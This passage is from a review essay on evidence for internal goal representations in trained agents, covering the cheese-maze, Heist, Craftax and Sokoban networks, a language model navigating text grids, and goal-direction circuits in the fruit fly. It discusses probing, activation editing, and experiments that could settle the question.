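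The design of the task favours the signal-tracking interpretation. The cheese is visible at every step and the network has no memory, so channel 55 must get the cheese's position from the current image each time. If the channel were only a processed copy of the image, with the cheese marked and most other details removed, its activity would move with the cheese, and replacing it with activity from a different maze would change the mouse's choice. The mouse would also go to a false mark, and it would ignore the cheese if an experimenter erased its mark. These are the main results, and none of them requires the channel to represent the cheese as a goal.

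Such a copy guides the mouse's actions and can be wrong, which a successful probe alone would not show. But it falls short of a target estimate, which has to persist and change while the cue is absent. If an experimenter set channel 55 to a false position for only one step, the network would compute the true position from the next image, and the edit's only lasting effect would be the mouse's changed location.

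The cheese vector provides further evidence for position. Imagine that the mouse goes to the cheese whenever

12g / d > 3

where *d* is the distance to the cheese in steps, *g* is the strength of the mouse's interest in cheese, and 3 is the pull of the corner. When *g* is 1, the mouse goes to any cheese fewer than four steps away. An edit that reduced *g* to 0 would make it ignore cheese everywhere. An edit that erased the mark on one square would make it ignore only the cheese there. Mini and colleagues found that a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, subtracting the vector also had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture.

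In at least one maze, the mouse behaved differently when the researchers subtracted the vector than when they removed the cheese, so the vector does something else as well. Another possible explanation for the limited transfer is that the network contains many small cheese-seeking circuits, each responsible for one area. Subtracting the vector might then remove the mouse's interest in cheese in one area only. With only one kind of object in the maze, an experimenter cannot easily distinguish an agent that has stopped seeing cheese in one area from one that has stopped wanting it there.

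Another reader suggested subtracting the cheese vector at other layers. At the input, the subtraction removes the cheese from the picture, and it should keep doing so while the network is mainly decoding what it sees. If the method stopped working at some layer, that would suggest the network had begun to choose a route there, though it could also mean that later activity depends more heavily on where the mouse is.

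Evidence from the last convolutional layer suggests that the position information becomes a signal for which way to move. Another researcher compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. The total activity of channel 121 in that layer was high when the way was up. With cheese in the training region, the way to the cheese was nearly always up when the total was high, and the mouse went up. With the cheese elsewhere, the way to the corner was often up when the total was high. The mouse still went up about 95% of the time in those high-activity cases, usually away from the cheese.

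The researcher then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse's success rate rose from 40% to 52%. Zeroing the channel removed a push in the wrong direction but gave the mouse no more information about the cheese. This channel is closer to "go up" than to "cheese here" or "seek cheese". Both the cheese and the corner affect it, so the network must start to combine the two by this layer. The layers between channel 55 and channel 121 are a better place than channel 55 to look for anything resembling a preference for one over the other.

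### Tests that could settle the question

Hiding the cheese from the existing network would achieve little, because it has no memory and is bound to fail. The test needs a recurrent version of the network, trained on mazes where the cheese can be anywhere. In some training episodes, the cheese should vanish from the picture after a random number of steps but remain in place for the mouse to find.

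The researcher would first identify the channels that track the visible cheese, then check whether activity in those channels or elsewhere in the network still marks its square after it vanishes. If that activity disappears throughout the network, the channels only track the visible cheese. If it persists, the researcher would replace it once, after the cheese has vanished, with activity from a run in which the cheese was elsewhere. If the network uses this activity as an estimate of the target's location, the mouse should head to the other square and stay on course without further edits.

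The mouse might also have stored only an instruction, such as "turn left at the fork". To rule this out, the researcher could move the mouse to a different part of the maze after the cheese vanishes and let the network see the mouse's new position. The mouse could still find its way if it had stored the cheese's position, but would go to the wrong place if it had stored only a turn. Some trials should keep the cheese visible after the move, to check that the mouse can navigate from its new position at all.

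A goal-switch test needs a second object, such as a gem, and a marker in the picture that indicates whether the cheese or the gem will bring a reward. Just recording the cheese-tracking channels during this test would be useful. If they respond to the cheese equally strongly whichever object the mouse is seeking, they carry the cheese's position. If their activity fades when the marker indicates the gem, they carry something more like a combination of the cheese's position and whether it is the current goal.

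The researcher could then replace activity in a maze with a fork, as in the following table. The marker indicates cheese throughout.

| What the edit changes | Cheese left, gem right | Gem left, cheese right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Goes left | Goes right |
| The goal, from cheese to gem | Goes right | Goes left |
| The cheese's position, to the right-hand branch | Goes right | Goes right |

As with the food and water on the line, only the swapped layout separates the two edits. But the marker introduces the same problem as the visible cheese. If the marker stays visible, the activity that switches the mouse's goal might be only a processed copy of it. The strongest version of the test would show the marker and both objects at the start, remove all three, and then make a single edit. An agent that passed would be tracking both what it was seeking and where that thing was, and the researcher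 could change each separately.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that would be a convenient starting point. The agents are convolutional networks that take images of 8 × 8 mazes as input and learn to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Brown and Young then trained some of them further with a different object as the goal. To measure each agent's preferences, they placed every pair of 24 objects (276 pairs) in mazes and recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 episodes per pair.

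They gave each object a score, such that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Under this strict requirement, an agent that chooses A over B 88% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should choose A over C about 95% of the time. For 108 agents trained without distracting objects, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting. The agents had never had to choose between most of these objects during training.

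After the second period of training, agents also still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more strongly and learned less about the new feature. Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, unlike in the agents that followed a single colour channel.

A network can show consistent preferences without having a goal state, although an agent with goals would be expected to show them too. A network whose fixed weights make crosses more attractive than rings would produce the same scores, just as a swimmer can respond more strongly to one chemical than another. Brown and Young changed their agents' preferences by training them further, which alters the weights. The goal-switch test checks for activity that changes the preference while the weights stay the same.

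Their scores would make such an edit easier to evaluate. Suppose an agent scores a red cross 2 points higher than a black ring, so it chooses the cross 88% of the time. An edit to its goal should reverse the difference, so that it chooses the cross 12% of the time regardless of where the two objects are. An edit to the cross's position would change the agent's choice in some layouts but not others.

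## Trained agents in Heist, Craftax, Sokoban and grid worlds

The cheese maze contained only one thing to seek, so experiments there could not test whether the network had a separate state for its goal. Researchers have also edited agents in environments with more to choose between. Heist has keys and a gem, Craftax has many crafting and survival tasks, Sokoban has boxes and targets, and the grid worlds have a goal square on a grid written out as text.

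### Heist: one set of channels for four objects

Heist is a video game set in randomly generated mazes. The agent has to collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and open the matching locks before it can reach a gem. Researchers trained a smaller version of the cheese network, with five convolutional layers instead of 15, until it almost never failed at the game. Like the cheese network, it takes an image of the maze as input and has no memory.

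The cheese network had dedicated channels for the cheese, but in this network the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem. The researchers had the agent walk through a T-shaped maze and recorded the network's activity four times at every step, with the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem at the end of the arm. A channel's average activity rose and fell in almost the same pattern whatever the object (the correlation averaged 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth), but the object shifted the whole pattern up or down. For instance, a channel that went from −9 to −5 on the way to one key might go from −7 to −3 on the way to another.

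In the first layer, five specialised channels detect blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five detect red keys and three detect the gem. By the second layer, the network has merged these signals.

If the level of activity determines which object the agent seeks, changing the level should change its choice. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. Without any edit, the agent collected the blue key first in 93% of trials, although it could have walked straight to the gem. The researchers then shifted every activation in the fourth layer by the same amount. Adding 4.8 made the agent collect the green key first in 94% of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it collect the red key first in 52%. The agent could still find its way around the maze after these changes.

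This edit more plausibly changes the agent's goal than any edit to the cheese network does, because it adds the same number at every square and so doesn't encode a false key location. But the numbers don't correspond to objects in a consistent way. In the second layer, the agent went for the red key most often (75% of trials) when the researchers added 0.3, whereas in the fourth layer they had to subtract. They could not predict which number would lead to which object.

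The cross-shaped maze also allows a simpler explanation. The researchers varied each object's position within its arm, but if the green key was always in the same arm, a shift that merely pushed the agent towards that arm would produce the same 94%. Swapping the green and blue keys and repeating the shift would show which explanation is correct.

### Places still to visit

The researchers explain the shifts by following the channels through whole episodes. Activity is strongly negative in the parts of the maze where the agent still has to go, and it jumps to nearly zero around an object when the agent collects it. In one fourth-layer channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Adding 4.8 everywhere would raise the starting average to −7.8, which resembles a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This does not explain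 why subtracting should lead to the red key, and the researchers remain unsure why it does.

The researchers tested the idea by clamping the activity to zero in three of the four arms. The agent could still walk anywhere, but in every run it went to the object in the fourth arm. They then shuffled the objects between the arms, and the agent avoided the clamped arms whatever was in them. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect every time.

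Clamping an arm mattered even when the blue key was elsewhere, so the clamped activity looks more like a map of places worth visiting than an instruction to seek the blue key. However, the channels might simply mark every visible object, in which case clamping a region would erase the mark of whatever was there. The jump in activity when the agent collects a key fits both accounts, since the key also disappears from the picture. An experimenter could separate the two accounts by leaving the picture of a collected key on the screen. Activity around that picture should then fade only if the channels mark places worth visiting.

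The clamping result is also the most reliable because the channels often reach zero on their own late in an episode, whereas the uniform shifts put the network into states it does not normally enter. Another experiment has the same problem. The researchers set a channel to a chosen value at a single location and found that different values attracted the agent as different objects would, but most of the values that worked were beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activity.

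Probes on the third layer identified the next object with 99.3% accuracy. This is weak evidence for a goal state, because the image shows which keys are left, and the next key is always the first one remaining in the order blue, green, red.

### Craftax: a null result and a transplant

Craftax is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns a reward the first time it completes each of many achievements. Many achievements depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. An agent that reasoned about goals would therefore have many uses for intermediate goals. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studies a network with about 5 million weights that receives stored past observations along with the current one.

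The author trained linear probes on the network's activity to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. These probes did no better than probes on the raw observation, and steering with their weights failed.

The author concludes that the agent does not seem to represent explicit goals. The results are compatible with that, but the agent could also represent a goal that the experiment failed to detect. An agent with no wood that is standing next to a tree will probably gather wood next, and a probe can learn this from the observation alone. A fairer comparison would use only moments when the observation does not make the next choice clear, such as when a cow and a tree are equally close and the agent needs both food and wood. If the probe on the network's activity predicted those choices better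 than the probe on the observation, it would have found information that the observation does not contain.

The failed steering is more direct evidence, but it tests only the directions that these probes found. A probe for "will gather wood next" may rely mainly on activity that signals a nearby tree, because a nearby tree predicts wood-gathering in ordinary play. Adding that activity would then falsely signal a nearby tree without changing the network's goal. A linear probe could also miss a goal that the network encodes non-linearly.

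The author had more success editing the weights. They trained copies of the trained agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, while penalising changes to the weights. They then transplanted only the most-changed weights from each copy into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough to make the original agent do as well at the new task as the fully retrained copy.

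Retraining repeatedly on the same reward, with different game worlds, changed many of the same weights. This is very unlikely to be chance. If each of five runs had picked 25,000 weights at random, the expected number common to all five would be

5,000,000 × 0.005⁵ ≈ 0.00002

The sets of weights for similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, also overlapped considerably. When the author transplanted the weights for two tasks together, the agent usually pursued both.

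The author interprets the agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes", which are learned reactions tied to particular goals that retraining strengthens or weakens. Each set of weights served one task, so the agent does not seem to have a general ability to reason towards a goal, which an experimenter could direct at a new goal. This interpretation is plausible, but the transplants do not test it directly. Making a torch takes several steps, including mining coal and taking it to a crafting table, but ordinary training had already taught the agent these steps. Its success with a transplant could therefore come from stronger habits or from reasoning about what making a torch requires.

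One way to distinguish the two would be to give the torch-making agent far more coal than it could use. If it kept mining coal at the same rate, its mining would be a reflex. If it stopped, the result would be less clear, because the agent can see how much coal it has and a reflex can depend on that too.

The transplants also leave open whether the agent has a goal state, because they change its weights and not its activity.

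### Sokoban: channels for future pushes

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck and may make the puzzle impossible. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what each move does. The network has three layers of 32 channels, with each channel laid out like the board, and it runs through the layers three times before every move.

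They inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as *path channels*, which mark future moves. For example, high activity at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Short-range path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-range ones cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. When two boxes must cross the same square, the network can store the second box's plan in a long-range channel, then move it to a short-range channel once the first box has passed.

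The network builds its plan from both ends. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and a target is on square 5. In a simplified version of the process, the network marks square 1 in the "box right" channel because the box is there, and square 4 because a push from there would put a box on the target. The network's filters then copy the first mark forward to square 2 and the second back to square 3, which completes the box's route.

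Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same filters copy the negative values back along the route, erasing its last few squares so that another route can grow. When two routes leave the same box, the short-range channels for different directions suppress each other at that square until only one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this in a level they built with two equally good routes. When they zeroed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

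These channels contain information that is hard to read from the board. A simple model given the positions of the walls, boxes, targets and agent could barely predict any channel's activity (correlations below 0.2). Adding the agent's future moves raised the correlation to about 0.66 for the channels that mark box pushes. Bush and colleagues likewise found that, unlike in Craftax, probes on a similar network's activity predicted future moves far better than probes on the board.

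### Changing the plan

To test whether the network relied on these channels to carry information from one step to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' stored values and let the network recompute them from its other activity and the board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the larger effect of the path channels is not due only to their number. The network relies on stored information even though it receives the whole board as input at every step.

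They also edited the channels to change the agent's next move. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels. It worked in about 99% for the channels that hold only the next move, but this is less interesting because those channels are one step from the output.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of this network, used probes for the same purpose. Its best figures were 82.5% for box moves and only 20.7% for agent moves. The later study attributes the gap to the probes putting weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. This matters for the Craftax result because steering with a probe can fail even when the network has an internal state that would redirect it.

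Bush and colleagues, whose edits made their agent walk a longer route, also changed the routes along which it pushed boxes. They added activity representing "no push from here" along a box's short route, and activity representing the first push of a longer one. When they made these edits in the last layer, the agent pushed the box along the longer route in 80.6% of levels, compared with 4.1% when they added random vectors of similar size.

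Another edit shows that the planning process matters as well as the finished plan. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's memory once, at the start, so that it contained parts of two routes, one of 13 steps and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both without further edits and chose the longer one. When the longer route started three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network seems to favour whichever route connects first and most strongly, which in normal play is usually the shortest. The experiment used only one hand-made level.

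In the 2024 study, when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed that. The network's input included the whole board, so it had the information it needed to correct the plan.

### Why signal tracking struggles with Sokoban

In Sokoban, an activation on an empty square can indicate which way the agent will push a box that will not get there for another 30 moves. The right direction depends on walls, targets and other boxes elsewhere on the board, so it can't be determined from a local cue at that square. This differs from a signal tracker's activity, which reflects current or recent readings.

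The activity also changes while the input stays the same. Bush and colleagues made their agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation on an unchanged board. Over those rounds, their probes predicted the agent's eventual moves with increasing accuracy. The 2024 study found that the network often delays on its own by walking in circles before acting, and that its plan changes 60% faster while it does so. A policy that responded only to current readings would not benefit from the delay.

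The network builds routes, discards those that hit walls and selects among the rest. Because the board and the network's weights determine the plan, this computation could still be called an elaborate reaction to the board. That description would have to include all of these steps, though, so it would not resemble the four-number table of a chemical-following agent.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence that it works out routes internally is strong, and they found the same kinds of channels and filters in four other networks trained from different random starts. The evidence for a goal state is much weaker, because the network starts its backward routes wherever the picture contains a target, so its tendency to seek targets may lie entirely in its fixed weights.

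The 2024 study also trained probes to read which target the agent would fill next. Editing activity along the probes' directions changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% when any of several alternatives counted. The choice of target may simply result from which routes connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues also cannot yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan.

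### A language model that reads the grid

Arghal and colleagues gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text grid with one symbol per square and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole grid at every step and wrote out some reasoning before choosing one move. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and in layout from open rooms to mazes with a single route between any two points.

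The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Its accuracy fell from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

The model was less robust to objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and then reached the goal. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. A third layout had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3% of trials and reached the goal in 71.4%, slightly less often than in the same layout without the key (75.5%).

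The useless key works much like a false cue. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. The model's instructions may also have contributed, because they described at some length how keys open doors, even in grids with no door. Repeating the test with instructions that call the object a stone, or that say the key does nothing, would help separate the two explanations.

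### What the probes found before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it began reasoning, and again just before it answered. They trained probes to predict what was on a square from this activity and the square's coordinates. A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70% of squares correctly, while linear probes identified 20% to 39%.

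The probe located the goal only roughly. Arghal and colleagues report that, on the largest grids, it correctly labelled 87% of the true goal squares, but only 7% of the squares it labelled as goals were goals. It therefore marked about 12 squares for every real goal square (0.87 / 0.07). The marked squares clustered around the goal, and the probe's single best prediction was less than two squares off on average.

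After the model had reasoned, the probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the proportion of goal squares it detected fell from 83% to 56%. But a second probe, which predicted the next ten moves at once, got the first move right more often after reasoning (66.5%) than before (41.5%). For sequences of five or more moves, it did better with the activity from before reasoning, although it got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get five right about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵), but this is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares.

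Arghal and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from a broad picture of the grid to the choice of the next move. The model has usually chosen a move in its written reasoning by the time it answers, so part of the change may simply come from the probe picking up that written decision. A comparison with a probe trained on the written reasoning would show how much the model's activity adds.

They also tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own map of the grid, by working out the best moves on each decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many mistakes come from an imprecise map rather than from not pursuing the goal.

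The figure needs a comparison with chance. In an open area with the goal up and to the right, "up" and "right" are both best moves. If the decoded map wrongly puts the goal down and to the left, "down" and "left" are best on the map, so any mistake, even a random one, will match the map. In line with this, the share was highest in fairly open grids (88.4%) and lowest in the densest mazes (37.4%), where there is usually one best move. In such a maze, a random mistake would match a wrong map's single best move about a third of the time.

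Allowing several possible goal positions on each map raised the agreement further, but also made more moves count as correct. The real grid predicted the model's moves better than the single decoded map did.

To test cause and effect, Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activity in one run with its activity from another, in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and the best move was different. Replacing one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but replacing all the layers at once always did. None of the 144 control replacements, which were not expected to change the move, changed it.

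Replacing activity in a single layer may fail because later layers can read the grid from the prompt again. Replacing it in every layer succeeds, but that success is hard to interpret. Replacing every layer's activity at the grid's symbols is close to giving the model a different grid, and replacing it just before the answer may only copy over a finished decision. These experiments show that the model's moves depend on activity at those points in the text, but not that they depend on the goal position the probe decoded.

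### The same four questions for each agent

| Agent | Does it contain information about targets? | Do its actions depend on that information? | Can an edit to its activity redirect it? | Does the information outlast the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | Yes, about where to go and which object is next | Yes, for where to go | Yes, to an unclamped arm in every run, and to the green key in 94% of trials | No, the network has no memory |
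| Craftax | Nothing found beyond the observation | Not shown | Not with the probes' directions; transplanted weights did change its behaviour | Untested |
| Sokoban | Yes, about target squares and routes to them | Yes, for the routes | Yes for routes, rarely for the choice of target | Plans last from step to step, but the targets stayed visible |
| Language model | Yes, about the goal's approximate position | Not shown for the decoded position | Only by replacing every layer | Untested with a hidden goal |

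Of the four agents, the Sokoban network has the strongest evidence of internal guidance, and the Heist network has the best candidate for a switchable goal. Neither result shows that an agent keeps an estimate of its target, because the agents could see their targets throughout. Arghal and colleagues tried hiding parts of the grid until the model came near them, but left this version for later work because GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both backtracked needlessly and walked into known dead ends. Newer models may cope better. Even so, this version would not test occlusion, because the goal started out hidden and stayed visible once found.

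The Sokoban network would be the easiest to test, because it has memory and researchers can already read its plans. An experimenter could let it form a plan, erase one target from its input but leave that target in the game, and then move the box off the planned route. If the network had stored the target's position, it could plan a new route there, but if it had stored only the old pushes, it would have no plan for the box's new square. Failure would mean little unless the network had been trained on levels where targets sometimes disappear, because the existing network may need to see a target to keep extending routes back from it.

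## Cue shifts, cue removal and goal steering in the fly

Researchers have studied one small circuit in the fruit fly by shifting a cue, removing it, imposing new goal directions on the brain and silencing the cells involved. Nobody has tested a single internal state of the maze, Heist or Sokoban networks in so many ways, so the fly is a useful standard for judging results on artificial networks.

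### A compass, a goal direction and a comparison

The circuit lies in the central complex, in the middle of the insect brain, and three groups of cells matter most here. EPG cells form a ring that works as a compass. A bump of high activity moves round the ring as the fly turns, and its position indicates the fly's current heading. FC2 cells, in the neighbouring fan-shaped body, have their own bump, which indicates the direction the fly is set to walk, even when it briefly faces another way. PFL3 cells receive both signals and drive the turns that bring the fly's heading into line with that direction.

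Neuroscientists call the FC2 direction a goal, but it is narrower than a goal state because it determines which way the fly walks, not which of several targets it seeks.

The wiring had already hinted at what PFL3 cells do. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* maps the connections and finds that PFL3 cells shift the heading signal by about 90° to one side or the other, as a circuit for turning towards a goal would need. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, then recorded from the cells and found that each one's firing rate fits

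r = f(cos(H − H₀) + d cos(G − G₀))

Here H is the fly's heading, G is its goal direction, and H₀ and G₀ are the heading and goal direction at which the cell responds most. The weight of the goal signal, d, is about 0.63. The function f stays near zero for weak input and rises steeply for strong input.

A fly has 24 PFL3 cells, which the researchers treat as 12 pairs. Both cells in a pair receive the same goal signal, but the one that steers right responds most to headings left of that goal, and the one that steers left responds most to headings right of it. When the fly faces left of its goal, the right-steering cells therefore fire more in total, and the fly turns right. The curve f is essential. If the cells only added their inputs, the high and low values round the circle would cancel, and the two sides would always have equal totals. Because f gives extra weight to cells with two strong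 inputs, the difference between the sides comes out close to

turn ∝ sin(G − H)

with angles measured clockwise and positive values meaning a right turn. A fly facing 30° left of its goal gets half the maximum signal, and one facing 90° left gets the full signal.

The formula also gives zero when the fly faces directly away from its goal, so a fly that followed it could get stuck there. In *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) found that real flies turn at least as fast after a 180° shift of their surroundings as after a 90° shift. They traced this to a fourth group, PFL2 cells, which are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. Stimulating these cells made flies turn, often in an unpredictable direction. They inferred each fly's goal from its path instead of recording it, so the study supports the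 account of steering but does not test the FC2 signal.

### Jumping the cue by 90 degrees

Mussells Pires and colleagues fixed a fly's head in place and let the fly walk on a floating ball inside a curved screen that showed one vertical bar. The bar moved as the fly turned, as a distant landmark would. In this set-up, flies often pick a seemingly arbitrary direction relative to the bar and keep to it for hundreds of body lengths.

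The researchers then abruptly moved the bar by 90°, held it still for two seconds, and gave the fly control of it again. Flies often turned until the bar was back in its old position. This correction is weak evidence of a stored goal, because a fixed reaction such as "turn until the bar is 60° to the left" would also produce it. The recordings provide more evidence. In 14 trials with five flies, the EPG bump moved by about 90° along with the bar. In 17 trials with seven other flies, the FC2 bump on average stayed where it was.

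Those trials were only 7% of the total. The researchers counted a trial only if the fly had been holding a steady course, the bar landed on a visible part of the screen, the neural signal was strong, and the fly came back to within 30° of its earlier heading. The last condition is reasonable because a fly that sets off in a new direction may have changed its goal, in which case its FC2 bump should move. But it also selects trials partly by their outcome. If the FC2 bump steers the fly, excluding flies that failed to return also excludes trials in which the bump moved, so the result cannot show how often the bump stays in place when the bar jumps. Without the steady-course and return conditions, 59% of trials qualified and the results were generally the same.

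The bump might also have stayed in place because it follows a slow average of the fly's recent headings, which would barely change in two seconds. The bump moved quickly at other times, which is evidence that it isn't generally slow to move. Moving the bump artificially is a better test.

### Setting the goal with a laser

Mussells Pires and colleagues made FC2 cells sensitive to light, then used a laser to stimulate two sites in the fan-shaped body alternately, for 30 seconds at a time. The sites were about half the structure's width apart, so if position there represents direction, stimulating them should send the fly in nearly opposite directions. Across 16 flies, the average headings for the two sites differed by 166°, compared with about 173° predicted from the sites' measured positions.

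Ten control flies received the same laser treatment but lacked the light-sensitive protein. Their FC2 activity didn't change measurably, and their headings for the two sites overlapped more. Between stimulations, the researchers moved the laser to a part of the brain without the protein. This kept the total light constant, so a change in brightness could not explain the turns.

Stimulating a given site made each fly head in a consistent direction relative to the bar, but the direction differed from fly to fly. This fits the account, because each fly's compass has its own offset from the bar. It also counts against the idea that one site makes flies face the bar and the other makes them avoid it.

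When Mini and colleagues raised one activation in the maze network, the mouse often went to roughly the matching place. The fly result is comparable and has one advantage, since the prediction was an angle, which a general disturbance is unlikely to match. The fly method was less exact. The weaker imaging laser seems to have activated some FC2 cells between trials, so the researchers ignored the flies' behaviour then. Flies that were standing still also turned more slowly or not at all.

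The stimulation shows that FC2 activity can set the direction of walking, but the memory of that direction may be stored elsewhere. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the FC2 bump drift even though the fly's goal seemed unchanged over a longer period. They suggest that the strengths of the connections onto FC2 cells could store the memory, and that the bump could pass it on to the steering cells.

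### Silencing the compass and the steering cells

To find out what flies need to remember a direction, Mussells Pires and colleagues blew air at them for 30 seconds from a fixed direction relative to the bar. The flies turned to face the wind. The researchers then switched the air off and jumped the bar by 180°, so that a fly that kept walking straight would be going the wrong way. Flies typically turned back to the direction the wind had come from, relative to the bar. Each fly completed three trials for each of six wind directions.

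Flies with silenced EPG cells still faced the wind while it blew, but they did not return to its direction after it stopped. Their response to the wind serves as a control for damage to movement, because it shows that they could still feel wind, turn and walk. They had lost the ability either to learn the direction or to use it once the wind had stopped. The built-in control makes this result easier to interpret than most ablations of trained networks.

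Disabling PFL3 cells had a smaller effect. The researchers used a toxin that blocks a cell's output, but could deliver it to only about 10 of the 24 cells. These flies held 0.55 to 1.33 fewer of the six directions than flies with an inactive version of the toxin. The model predicts a loss of about this size when 7 to 17 cells are silent.

This loss was clear in one run of the experiment and borderline in another, and a different way of silencing the cells gave only a weak trend. In the run with the clear result, the flies with the toxin also faced the wind less accurately while it was blowing, so the toxin may have harmed their steering in general. But the difference in memory remained when the researchers compared only flies with similar accuracy in the wind. Stimulation gave stronger evidence, since activating PFL3 cells on one side of the brain made flies turn to that side. Activating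 PFL1 cells, which look similar but have different connections, did not.

### Following the edge of a plume

These experiments gave the fly a direction and then removed the cue, but the fly had no particular place to reach. A smell gives it something to find, but the upwind runs and local searches that Matheson and colleagues produced with light need little more than a reaction to odour and a reaction to its loss. In *Olfactory navigation in arthropods*, Steele, Lanz and Nagel (2023) describe the search as having no particular direction.

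Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, found more organised behaviour. Their flies also walked on a ball, but in darkness, and a nozzle kept the wind coming from one direction in the virtual world. A computer added the smell of vinegar whenever the fly's virtual position was inside a corridor 50 mm wide and a metre long. The wind was the fly's only external cue to direction, and it did not show which side the corridor was on.

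When the odour corridor ran parallel to the wind, 40 flies travelled upwind along one edge of it. A fly would enter the odour, leave after about five seconds on average, wander in clean air, and return to the same edge. Flies crossed to the other side in fewer than 4% of their visits. They made most of their upwind progress inside the odour but spent more time outside it.

In one version, the smell grew stronger towards the upwind end, as it would near a real source. In another, Siliciano and colleagues made it weaken as the flies advanced. The average paths were indistinguishable. A tracker that turned back whenever the smell weakened would have headed downwind in the second version, so the flies were not climbing the gradient along the corridor. They were still using the sharp change in smell at its edge. They could also follow that edge when light activated the smell neurons of both antennae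 together, so they did not need to compare one antenna with the other.

The flies' returns from clean air are the best candidates for behaviour guided by memory. Some flies wandered hundreds of millimetres from the edge, spent tens of seconds without odour, and then came back by a shorter, more direct path than they had taken out. To see whether chance could explain this, Siliciano and colleagues split the 40 flies' paths outside the odour into straight runs and turns, and built simulated paths by drawing from these at random. The simulated flies often found the edge again, but their paths were much longer than the real ones, and the way back was as long as the way out.

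This comparison rules out a random search with the same runs and turns, but not every search without a memory of direction. Shuffling destroys the order of the turns, and a fly that always walked in a loop after losing the smell would also return efficiently. To rule out such a habit, the experimenters had to change or remove the corridor.

### When the plume vanishes

Siliciano and colleagues tilted the corridor by 45° or 90° relative to the wind, and flies still followed its edge (21 flies at 45°, 20 at 90°). The tilt is useful because flies tend to walk upwind anyway. At 90°, a fly that leaves on the upwind side must walk downwind to get back. When the simulated flies had the real flies' upwind bias, they strayed far from the tilted corridors and often never returned.

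The researchers then let flies follow a corridor for ten minutes and removed it while each fly was outside, using 12 flies in the upright corridor, 11 in the one tilted by 45° and 6 in the one tilted by 90°. Over the next two minutes, the flies kept heading in the direction that had previously led back to the odour, even when this took them hundreds of millimetres from where they had last smelled it. Neither a habit of walking in loops nor the flies' usual preference for walking upwind would produce such a course. The groups are small, especially the last, but the remembered direction changed with the tilt, as expected of a stored direction.

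In another experiment, the corridor jumped 20 mm away each time the fly left it. The 24 flies kept walking until they reached the new edge. Unlike flies that have lost a drop of sugar, they did not linger where they had last met the odour.

Flies can also go the wrong way by following the stored direction. When the second segment of a corridor tilted the opposite way from the first, most flies kept heading in the direction that suited the first segment and missed the second. Siliciano and colleagues then gave some flies a single training session, in which odour arrived when they happened to walk in the direction needed for the second segment. These flies followed the second segment much better. Training in the direction that suited the first segment did not produce this improvement.

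Siliciano and colleagues describe the memory with a simple rule, which they fitted to the flies' paths. Each time the fly enters the odour, its stored direction changes by

m ← 0.73m + 0.44v

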